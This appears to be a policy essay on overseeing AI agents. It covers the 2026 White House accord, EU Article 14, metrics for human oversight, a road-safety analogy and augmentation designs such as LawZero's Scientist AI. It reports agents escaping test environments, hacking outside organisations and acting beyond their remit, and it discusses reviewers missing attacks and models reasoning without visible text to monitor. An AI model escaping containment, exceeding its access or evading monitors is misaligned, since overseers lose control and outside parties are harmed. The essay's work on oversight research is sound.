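On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator that does the same, and an independent board committee that oversees them all. The accord also covers what models do outside their intended limits, including hacking.

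The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

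Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". The accord could still matter a lot for agents, because these companies make most of the leading models. But it mainly covers what the models can do and whether they stay within their limits, so a company could keep all its promises and still sell an agent whose users approve nearly everything.

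### A stop button, or evidence that it works

Under these rules and promises, a company may have to give its users a way to intervene, such as a stop button, or provide evidence that people who can intervene actually prevent harm. Zhu and Cai warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and argue that agents should get wider powers only where evidence shows that they can detect failures, recover safely and remain under suitable human control.

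Article 14 mostly requires that overseers have the means to do their job. They must be "enabled" to monitor, override and stop a system, and an inspector could confirm much of this by looking at the product. The word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask for more, but the article doesn't specify what share of problems overseers must catch or how quickly they must respond. The White House accord and the American agencies' practices come closer to requiring evidence that oversight works, because both call for checks on the controls. Like Article 14, they set no pass mark, and nobody can enforce them.

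A duty to provide means of oversight is hard to defend if permission prompts can satisfy it, because people in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The duty is still clear and inexpensive to meet, and a small company can comply without hiring a thousand testers. It also avoids the risk that a badly designed performance test could reward makers for passing the test instead of protecting users.

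### What a performance test would measure

Suppose a tester gives 50 developers a copy of the workshop's online shop, an agent and a normal day's work. The tester plants some harmful actions among the agent's ordinary ones. A useful test would measure detection, time, workload and recovery.

Detection is the share of harmful actions that the developer or the automated reviewer catches. The tester would also count the harmless actions they block. Small tests can mislead. If people catch 17 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Even a reviewer that independently has a 90% chance of blocking an attack each time has only about a 35% chance of blocking it ten times in a row.

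Catching an action prevents harm only if someone stops it soon enough. If *n* is the time it takes to notice, *s* the time it takes to stop the agent, and *h* the time until the harm is done, then the person must satisfy

*n* + *s* < *h*.

A developer who needs 20 seconds to notice a deletion and five more to stop it can interrupt one that takes several minutes, but not one that finishes in a second.

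Workload covers how many decisions people must make for the agent each hour and how much worse their decisions get over the day. Retesting the same people after several months would also show whether supervising agents makes them less skilled.

Finally, the tester would let some harmful actions succeed and ask the developer to repair the damage. Restoring the deleted orders would count as only a partial recovery if customers had already received cancellation emails. The tester should record how long the repair took and what the developer could not fix.

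Together, these measurements are more useful than a list of features. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. People notice 60 and stop 48 in time, and later they fully repair the damage from half of the other 52, leaving 26 that cause lasting damage. Another product with the same stop button, log and checkpoint might leave five. Both products would meet a requirement to provide those features, but published results would give buyers, insurers and regulators a reason to prefer the second.

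### Whether incidents drive adoption

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of this kind and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

Governments responded quickly. The accord's language on hacking followed these disclosures, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused it. A later incident has a more direct link to government action. An Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reports that this prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. By mid-October the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super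 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office, which had gained enforcement powers in August, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

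On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The legal basis for the investigations is uncertain, however, because some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

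These incidents have mainly produced pressure for containment, monitoring and reporting inside AI companies. They have not brought Article 14 forward or led to requirements for better plan approval. That makes sense, because a company has good reason to complain when an agent breaks into its systems, whereas perhaps nobody finds the small ledger error left by an agent that invents a £60 discount. Agents have no equivalent of the police reports that made road deaths easy to count.

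Relying on incidents also gives companies a reason to disclose less. The companies disclosed much of this information themselves, and others may share less if doing so leads to an investigation. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem. The Singapore Consensus also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so an incident may help mostly by making companies adopt methods they already know how to use.

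### What small organisations can supply

A small organisation can improve how a dominant agent's default works, even though it can't change which default the agent uses. Apollo Research did this in a two-week project with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of the attacks the automated reviewer had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

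Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had kept secret from Anthropic. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic had never seen these attacks, the improvement showed that it had done more than patch the examples it was given. The improved reviewer then became part of a default that reached far more users than Apollo's own product could have.

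Published comparisons could put pressure on several makers at once. Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 attacks against Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. No attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its automated reviewer on. The Codex figure may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Nothing shows that the test prompted the new version. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and buyers would have more reason to trust tests that no maker had commissioned.

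Benchmarks can have an even wider effect. SWE-bench, which began as a university project, influenced how engineers built coding agents. An oversight benchmark could direct similar effort toward the four measurements above, although it would cost more to run because it needs people. Open-source components also help, because the maker of a small accounting agent can use LangChain's approve, edit and reject controls instead of designing its own. An improvement to the shared code can then reach every product that installs the update.

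Small organisations have achieved less through their work on agent rules. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, provided one of the Singapore Consensus's three lead writers, and Trajectory Labs was among the contributors, but the result was guidance rather than law. Cornell's crash research is a better precedent, since it gave seat belt supporters evidence years before any rule required belts.

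Europe may now offer the best chance to influence standards. Almost all of its standards for high-risk AI are unfinished, and experts can usually join the work through their national standards body. A group with a tested way of measuring oversight could influence the standards before Article 14 starts to apply in December 2027.

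## What safer cars left unchanged, and what reducing car use achieved

Oversight features can make each use of an agent less dangerous, but total harm also depends on exposure, or how much people use agents. In road safety, the relationship between the two is exact:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person.

Safety features reduce deaths per mile. Challenging the car's dominance, by offering other ways to travel or keeping cars out of some places, should mainly reduce miles per person. Planetizen's *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm* argues that safety policy should treat the amount people travel as a risk factor in its own right, because a change in either miles travelled or crashes per mile tends to change total crashes by a similar proportion.

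### Safer miles, and more of them

According to Ditlow (2016), a car safety campaigner, crashes in the United States killed 50,894 people in 1966, the year of the first federal vehicle safety law, at a rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2014 they killed 32,675, at a rate of 1.07. The rate fell by about 80%, but deaths fell by only 36% because the number of miles driven more than tripled.

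Deaths fell by less than the death rate because Americans drove more. Dividing deaths by the rate gives about 925 billion miles driven in 1966 and 3,054 billion in 2014, 3.3 times as many. Nearly 168,000 people would have died in 2014 at the 1966 rate, and about 9,900 would have died in 1966 at the 2014 rate.

Some of that growth in driving was unavoidable, because the population grew by roughly 60%. Miles driven per person about doubled, while deaths per person fell by around 60%. That is a large improvement, but if people had driven half as much and deaths per mile had stayed the same, the remaining deaths would have been halved.

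Ditlow credits the 1966 laws and the measures that followed with averting 3.5 million deaths. This assumes that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at 5.50 for half a century, which is implausible. Even if vehicle technologies had cut all road deaths by the 56% that Kahane estimated for cars and light trucks, the rate would have fallen only to about 2.4. Better roads, better emergency medicine, less drink-driving and other changes must have more than halved it again.

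The rate did not improve overall between 2014 and 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths at 36,640, down 6.7% from the year before, and the rate at 1.10, the second lowest since records began in 1975. That rate is still slightly higher than Ditlow's figure for 2014. Because Americans also drove about 9% more than in 2014, 12% more people died. Automotive Fleet reports that deaths fell by another 2.5% in the first half of 2026, even though driving increased.

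The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an automated reviewer lets 11% of dangerous actions through and agents then attempt nine times as many of them, about as many will get through as before anyone added the reviewer.

### What a safer car does for everyone else

Belts and air bags protect people inside the car. Better brakes also help people outside it, but American pedestrians have gained little overall. Shi, Methoxha and colleagues (2021), in *Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands*, report that American pedestrian deaths rose from 4,109 in 2009 to 6,205 in 2019, with no matching rise in the share of people who walk. Possible reasons include distracted drivers, distracted pedestrians and more dangerous vehicles.

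Larger vehicles are a plausible cause. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a review of nearly 500 publications, cites an American study in which children hit by an SUV were eight times as likely to die as children hit by a traditional car. SUVs now make up 46% of car sales worldwide. Parents who buy one to protect their family may endanger other people's children.

Miner and colleagues attribute about 1.67 million deaths in 2019 to motor vehicles. Crashes caused 1.3 million of these, air pollution about 250,000, and lead from fuel, batteries and paint about 120,000. Even if cars never crashed, they would still cause about 370,000 deaths a year. Tighter exhaust rules have reduced pollution, but growth in the number of vehicles has been offsetting the gains. Electric cars have no exhaust, but their tyres and brakes still shed particles. They are also not much quieter than other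 cars above about 30 km/h, because most of a car's noise at those speeds comes from its tyres.

Safety features do not reduce the land that cars occupy. An off-street parking space takes up 25 to 33 square metres, about as much as the average person's living space in China, South Korea or Spain. Safer cars also do not help people who cannot drive and live far from any shop. Dependence on cars also reinforces itself. The share of American children who walk or cycle to school fell from about 48% in the 1970s to 10.7% in 2017, partly because parents think there is too much traffic, and driving the children adds to it.

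The review deliberately leaves out most of the benefits of cars, so it cannot show whether they do more harm than good. It does show how much harm a count of crash deaths leaves out, and measures of agent safety could leave out harms in the same way. A supplier whom the workshop's agent underpays is in a similar position to a pedestrian, because the supplier chose neither the agent nor its settings. No reviewer would stop the bookkeeper from gradually losing her skills, either.

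### Cincinnati votes on a slower car

Americans fought over the car's place in cities before they rebuilt those cities around it. The historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes how most people in 1910 thought of a street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played there, and adults crossed wherever they liked. Judges usually sided with pedestrians against motorists. By the 1920s, pedestrians made up about three-quarters of traffic deaths in cities.

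In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require every car used in the city to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The police would seal the device, and tampering with it would be an offence, Norton explains in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

People bought cars largely for their speed, and Norton argues that limiting it with governors would have cancelled the car's advantages over older vehicles. Governors are therefore a doubtful example of shaping, even though they look like a safety feature. Car dealers, manufacturers and motor clubs feared that nobody in a city would want a car that slow, and they fought the proposal as a threat to the car's future there.

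Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that one factory owner supplied the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66, while 2,200 donors gave the opponents $7,365.50. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the measure. Opponents warned in advertisements that it would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill as fast as the wheels would turn.

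The measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. It received only a third as many votes as its petitions had signatures, though Norton says he cannot be sure that every signature was genuine. Money surely helped the opponents, but a five-to-one advantage in spending probably does not explain a defeat of nearly seven to one. The opposition was broad, and some of its objections were sensible. For example, a rule for one city would have been awkward for anyone driving in from outside.

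In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton denies that a democratic majority chose to let the car take over the city. Cincinnati complicates his claim, because a large majority of voters there sided with the car by rejecting a particular device. But nobody had asked them whether to rebuild their city around driving.

The industry concluded from the vote that it had to change people's idea of what streets were for. It promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts gave people who crossed in the wrong place cards explaining that they had been jaywalking. In Los Angeles, the head of the local automobile club wanted police to expose jaywalkers to ridicule instead of arresting them, so that onlookers would learn from their embarrassment. By 1930, most Americans accepted that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles. Cincinnati's traffic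 deaths rose from 103 in the year of the vote to 201 in 1934.

### The Dutch take back some of the street

The Netherlands seemed to be going the same way after the Second World War. Driving increased sevenfold between 1950 and 1970, and cars displaced bicycles even in dense cities such as Amsterdam. In 1971, the worst year, crashes killed more than 3,300 people, including over 400 children, according to Asterisk's *Traffic Fatalities Are a Choice*. Bereaved parents led the protest movement Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), which demanded streets where children could play safely.

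During the oil embargo of 1973, the government closed some streets to cars on Sundays to save fuel, and the protesters used the crisis to push for lasting changes in transport policy. As Shi and colleagues recount, the national government paid for trials that towns could copy. In 1976, two cities tried out the *woonerf* ("living yard"), a residential street designed to slow cars down. Researchers measured traffic, speeds and crashes, and concluded that slow zones made the surrounding area safer. Also in 1976, The Hague and Tilburg got demonstration cycle routes, and Delft later built a whole network.

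In the early 1990s, the country adopted Sustainable Safety, an approach that assumes people will make mistakes and sometimes break rules. It calls for roads that make crashes less likely and less severe. On most city streets, cars should go no faster than is safe for the most vulnerable people there. Where cars go faster, cyclists should have separate paths. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that these measures cut road deaths by 30% between 1998 and 2007, compared with the number expected without them.

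Americans protested too, and in February 1970 students in San Jose buried a new Ford Maverick in a hole 12 feet deep. Bicycle sales boomed soon afterwards, but the boom faded because there were few good places to ride. Dutch campaigners also had an easier task than campaigners in Cincinnati, because they could start with a few streets instead of slowing every car everywhere.

Around 1970, both countries had about 250 road deaths per million people. By 2006–10, the American figure was 124 and the Dutch 40, according to Luoma and Sivak (2014), in *Why is road safety in the U.S. not on par with Sweden*. In 2025, it was about 107 in the United States and 42 in the Netherlands. (The small Dutch rise is misleading, because the 2025 figure comes from a fuller count.)

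The difference is greatest outside the car. Shi and colleagues estimated deaths per million users of each way of travelling:

| | Netherlands, 1970 | Netherlands, 2019 | United States, 1970 | United States, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 198 | 33 | 243 | 80 |
| Pedestrians | 434 | 22 | 590 | 686 |
| Cyclists | 148 | 33 | 741 | 486 |

The American pedestrian figures are too high because they rely on commuting data, which probably understate walking by a factor of two or three. After correcting for that, American pedestrians would still face 10 to 16 times the Dutch risk. The gap is similar when measured by distance. Streetsblog's *How Far Behind Is the U.S. in Street Safety* (2020) reports 11.2 American pedestrian deaths per 100 million kilometres walked in 2016–18, and about one in the Netherlands.

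### How much of the gap comes from driving less

Luoma and Sivak's data for 2009 make it possible to split the difference between the two countries using the identity.

| | United States | Netherlands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per billion km driven | 7.1 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Kilometres driven per person | 15,511 | 7,701 | 2.0 |
| Deaths per million people (the product) | 110 | 39 | 2.8 |

In proportional terms, the shorter distance driven accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and the lower death rate for the other third. If the Dutch had driven as much as Americans but kept their own death rate, they would have had about 650 more deaths a year.

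Researchers have not divided the remaining third precisely. Luoma and Sivak emphasise drivers' behaviour and the rules that govern it. In the Netherlands, 97% of drivers wore belts, compared with 85% in the United States, and the legal alcohol limit was lower. The Dutch had about 1,600 fixed speed cameras, while only 13 American states used speed cameras. Shi and colleagues give more weight to street design. Differences between the cars, other than size, probably explain little, because drivers in both countries could buy similar safety features.

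The rate is also an imperfect measure. NHTSA warns that geography strongly affects it. In 2013, a mile on a rural local road in the United States was 6.6 times as deadly as a mile on an urban interstate. The Dutch rate includes cyclists' deaths but not the kilometres they cycled, which makes Dutch driving look more dangerous than it is. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, ranks the Netherlands only tenth of 23 countries by this measure in *Dutch road safety in an international perspective*.

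Dutch driving per person more than doubled after the protests, from roughly 3,400 kilometres a year in 1970 to 7,701 in 2009, as the national total rose from about 45 billion kilometres to 127 billion. Americans were already driving more than twice as far per person as the Dutch before the protests began. The two-thirds share is therefore not good evidence that the protests saved lives mainly by reducing driving. The campaign may have kept Dutch driving from growing even more, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

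Over those four decades, Dutch deaths per billion kilometres driven fell by more than 90%, from roughly 70 to 5.1. Safer cars and better medical care account for some of that, as they do in the United States, but they cannot easily explain why Dutch pedestrians became so much safer while American pedestrians did not. Rebuilt streets are a better explanation, since they kept fast cars away from people on foot. The contest did more to limit where cars could endanger people than to reduce how far people drove.

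### What the Dutch kept

The Dutch did not replace the car. In 2006–10, they had 55 motor vehicles for every 100 people, compared with 85 in the United States. They also adopted the same safety features as other countries and wore their seat belts more consistently than Americans did. Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025* shows that deaths of people in cars fell from 543 in 2000 to 246 in 2010, accounting for more than half of the total fall in road deaths. Shaping the car and contesting its use both contributed to that total fall.

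Road deaths have since risen, from 640 in 2010 to 759 in 2025. Of the people killed in 2025, 281 were cyclists, more than the number killed in cars. Dutch News' *Traffic deaths peak, sharp rise among elderly male cyclists* (2026) attributes the latest rise to more cycling, especially by older people. The number of deaths therefore depends on how much people cycle as well as how much they drive. From 2021 to 2025, about 31% of cyclists' deaths came from falls and other accidents that involved no other road user, so even a country without cars would have some of these deaths. Likewise, the bookkeeper could still make mistakes when using an augmentation tool.

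The Dutch experience is therefore good evidence for challenging a dominant design in some areas only. For AI, that would mean reserving some kinds of work for people using augmentation tools and letting agents do the rest. The workshop could, for example, let an agent match routine bank transactions while the bookkeeper decided every disputed payment herself. Agents could still keep spreading elsewhere.

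Australia's record suggests that a country can achieve much of this without the Dutch attachment to cycling. Its cities sprawl and its people depend on cars about as much as Americans do, yet Shi and colleagues put its death rate at 53 per million, less than half the American figure. They credit an approach similar to Sustainable Safety, which Australia adopted early, in the 2000s. But a study they cite found that Australia had done more than the United States to curb driving and encourage other ways of travelling, so even there the benefits of safer roads are hard to separate from those of less driving.

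## Augmentation designs that compete with agents

When Dutch towns restricted cars, people could use bicycles, which already worked well. Anyone who wants to reserve some work for people needs an equally usable alternative to AI agents. Several groups are building or proposing alternatives, but they disagree about what is wrong with agents.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, thinks today's AI products leave people too little room to take part. Humans&, a start-up founded by former Anthropic, xAI and Google researchers, wants AI to help people work with each other. The researcher Geoffrey Litt wants software that shows people more instead of acting for them. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worries about AI systems that acquire their own goals.

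| Design | What the person does | What the AI does | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction model | Works alongside the AI and corrects it at any moment | Watches, listens and responds continuously, and passes longer jobs to a background model | People lose touch with work that runs without them |
| Humans& | Works with colleagues and answers the AI's questions | Looks things up, asks questions and remembers the answers | AI replaces people's contribution |
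| Heads-up display | Does the work and makes the decisions | Shows what the person would otherwise miss | People manage an assistant and stop seeing the work |
| Scientist AI | Asks questions and decides what to do with the answers | Estimates how likely statements are to be true | The AI pursues hidden goals |

### A model that listens while it talks

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, argues that people get pushed out of work "because the interface has no room for them". Most AI models take turns with their users. When the furniture workshop's bookkeeper types a question, the model receives nothing until she sends it, and it takes in nothing new while it answers, though she may already have found a delivery note that makes the answer irrelevant.

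The company quotes another developer's documentation for a recent model as evidence. According to the documentation, the model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively, partly because some found it too slow, and long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability. This fits the company's diagnosis, but it could also be because much of that coding work suits autonomy.

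An interaction model works in 200-millisecond steps. In each step it takes in that much sound, video and text and produces the same length of output, which may be silence. It handles input and output as one sequence, so pauses, interruptions and overlapping speech stay in its context. The blogger Sean Goedecke explains that a language model can't read and write at once, but it can switch between them quickly enough to listen while it speaks. He also points out that such models are not new. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* notes that the earlier ones were smaller and built for speed more than intelligence.

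Most voice products instead use a separate, simpler component to estimate when the speaker has finished. That component cannot follow an instruction such as "interrupt me if I misread a figure", because it cannot interpret the figures. An interaction model can in principle follow such an instruction. Suppose the bookkeeper holds the delivery note up to the camera and says, "So this was the early-payment discount. No, wait." The model can stay quiet while she reads, then mention that the note records two split boards.

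If she asks for every short payment since January, the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a background model, which searches the ledger while she continues talking with the interaction model. The background model sends back results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them up when they fit the conversation.

### How well it keeps up

Thinking Machines compared its first interaction model, TML-Interaction-Small, with voice models from OpenAI and Google. Higher scores are better, except for the delay.

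| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-Realtime-2.0, extended reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| Coping with interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Following instructions through a spoken conversation | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
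| Answering questions about live video | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| Spoken reasoning | 75.7 alone, 96.5 with the background model | 71.8 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

The model is clearly best at the timing of a conversation. Its interaction score is 66% above that of the OpenAI model with minimal reasoning and 43% above that of the Google model. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* overstates this lead by describing the score as nearly double those of its main competitors. The model is slightly behind both on video questions.

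The company also tried tasks that require a model to speak unprompted, such as counting someone's push-ups from video. Rival models stayed silent or gave wrong answers.

The background model cuts the error rate on spoken reasoning from 24.3% to 3.5%, so much of the difficult thinking happens in the part of the system that works by itself. The bookkeeper still directs the work if she uses it to search the ledger, but if she gets used to handing it whole reconciliations, she is using an agent with a voice interface.

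These tests grade the model's replies, in several cases to recorded speech or video. They don't measure whether a person does better work with the model. Fast, well-timed replies are probably necessary for close collaboration, but the bookkeeper could have a smooth conversation and still enter the wrong £60. Thinking Machines also says that very long sessions are difficult because audio and video quickly fill the model's context, and that its larger models are still too slow to use this way.

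### The case for keeping people in the work

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* gives a deeper reason for this approach. It concedes that AI can advance rapidly on its own in chess and mathematics, where someone can state a fixed goal and all the relevant information is available. But people in a shop or a kitchen pursue several goals at once, using local knowledge that they constantly update and have never written down. The essay compares an AI that tries to collect all this knowledge to a central planner trying to run an economy.

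The bookkeeper's memory of the split boards is a good example, although the delivery note also recorded them and an agent with access to the firm's paperwork could have found the record. The argument is strongest for knowledge that people cannot easily record, such as a sense that a supplier is in trouble. It weakens each time a firm connects another source of information to its agent.

The essay criticises the usual measure of AI progress, the length of task an AI can complete alone, because it ignores what people and AI achieve together. The essay offers no data on this joint work, and says each organisation has to assess whether AI improves its own people's judgement.

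Thinking Machines planned to open a limited preview of the interaction model within months and release it more widely later in 2026. In *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), it offered grants of $100,000 for related research, including ways for people to steer agents live during long tasks. Its main releases since then have been general-purpose models. *Inkling* (2026) introduced the first in July, with downloadable weights so that customers could retrain it on their own knowledge. The company trained it partly on agentic tasks. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the successor released in November was trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and had improved "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work".

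These models show that a company founded on human participation also trains AI to work without it. That doesn't mean the company has given up on augmentation, since one model can power both kinds of product.

Another release on 20 November makes oversight harder. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that the new model runs its middle layers three times for every token, so its 24 layers give 48 layer passes per token. Safety researchers were alarmed when The Information reported a similar technique, recurrent depth, at OpenAI. Thinking Machines says that the model can reason longer without writing its reasoning down, "which matters for monitoring". Anyone who runs an agent on this model gets less text to monitor.

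### Helping people work with each other

Interaction models focus on one person and one AI, but much work involves several people who each know something the others don't. Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, reports that humans& wants to improve collaboration between people, with AI helping on tasks such as internet searches. The startup plans to train models that ask users questions and store their answers.

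At the workshop, such a system might notice the £60 difference and ask the joiner who unloaded the timber whether anything was wrong with it. He would mention the split boards, and the bookkeeper would make the entry. Neither would need to know that the other had half the answer. The agent in the original example failed because it settled on a discount without asking anyone.

Bowden's January 2026 account describes what a three-month-old company hoped to build. The hard part is deciding whom to ask and when a question is worth the interruption, which is the same problem agents have with approvals. The stored answers could also work against the company's aim, because after a year of asking the joiner about deliveries, the system may have enough information to stop asking.

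### Showing instead of doing

*Enough AI Copilots! We Need AI HUDs* (Litt, 2025) argues for less conversation with AI. A HUD, or heads-up display, projects flight information onto glass in front of a pilot, who can read it without looking away from the sky. Litt builds on a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who objected to computers that act as a copilot and wanted ones that make people more aware of their surroundings.

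Litt's everyday example is the spellchecker, which underlines a word in red instead of discussing your spelling with you, so you see a mistake you would have missed. In programming, he suggests that a developer can have AI build a custom view of what the program is doing and then find a bug herself, instead of asking an agent to fix it.

The workshop's developer could use this approach to delete her test orders. AI builds a screen that lists every order beside a slider for the maximum price. When she moves the slider to £1, the 63 orders that would be deleted turn red, and she sees that three of them are for wood samples. She excludes those three and deletes the rest. With plan approval, she would have had to work out from a sentence about orders under £1 that the plan would also delete the sample orders.

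A display also has weaknesses. If the AI mistakenly leaves out some orders when it builds the screen, she has no reason to suspect that any are missing. A display that marks too many things in red will train her to ignore red, just as frequent permission prompts train people to click "yes". Displays also save her less time than an agent would. Litt accepts that delegation makes sense for routine, predictable work, and compares it to an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level. He wants the display for when something unusual happens and an expert has to take over.

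### A predictor with no stake in the answer

LawZero starts from a different problem, implicit agency, which is its term for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main causes. Models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which can favour answers that please or manipulate.

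LawZero's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor that explains evidence instead of imitating it. Suppose the timber supplier emailed to say it had credited £60. An ordinary language model learns from the email how suppliers write. Scientist AI's training data would record that the supplier made this claim on a certain date, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether it was true. LawZero calls this step contextualization.

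The ideal answer to any question is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior beliefs with the evidence. Say that before anyone looks at the delivery note, an early-payment discount is 70% likely and a credit for damage 30%. A note mentioning split boards would turn up in 5% of the discount cases and 70% of the damage cases. The probability of a credit for damage, given the note, is then

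(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 86%.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as "the boards were damaged in transit", and the predictor estimates the probability of each one. A person can then read the statements behind an answer.

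The most important restriction is consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor because of what its predictions bring about. Suppose a predictor announces that a timber supplier will go bankrupt, and the supplier does go bankrupt because the announcement drives its customers away. If training rewarded the forecast for coming true, it would favour predictors that make their own forecasts come true. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data instead. The bankruptcy could appear as an ordinary record in a later dataset, but it could not affect which version of the predictor training selects. The predictor can still answer questions about what a forecast would cause.

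Bengio and colleagues illustrate a stricter, mathematical version of this property with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's forecasts. A predictor with the property treats mirror-image outcomes alike. If it pulls the number towards +5 on one side of zero, it must pull equally towards −5 on the other, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the paper does not work out.

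Ordinary code around the predictor decides what to release. This code includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. If the answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the odds triple, and a guardrail that allows no more than a doubling withholds the answer. This assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which it may not be if a doctor is waiting for it.

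### What the safety case proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If *R* is at most one in a billion and *C* is at most a thousand, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

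The proof is short once *C* has a limit, so the argument depends mainly on whether the two numbers are really small. The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that fit together. If a plot needed 20 of them and each had an independent 10% chance, a random predictor would make them all about once in 10²⁰ tries. But mistakes are not always independent, since one misconception about how a dangerous chemical behaves could produce all 20.

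The argument for a small *C* is that training rewards accuracy and never rewards harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues accept that it could still favour them by accident, if what makes a predictor accurate also tends to make it dangerous. The theorem shows how strong this effect would have to be to matter, but not how strong it is. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the paper proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

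The theorem also assumes that nobody has rigged the training data or the prior beliefs to produce harmful answers. The software that separates claims from facts has to work on ordinary text, and the paper specifies what it must do but doesn't supply it. The predictor also has to apply the distinction in subjects where it has seen few confirmed facts. Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem measures danger by what the ideal posterior would expect, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal.

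The paper supports the claim that honest training serves both accuracy and safety, which is narrower than LawZero's conclusion that there is no trade-off between them. Whether a useful predictor can compete with other AI depends on further assumptions about how well it learns. The argument is unusually specific about what would have to be true, so researchers can try to show that part of it is false.

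### Why a non-agent can work without people

Scientist AI is neither an agent nor mainly an augmentation tool. LawZero's *Research* divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two and keep intelligence. An augmentation tool instead limits how much of the work the AI takes over.

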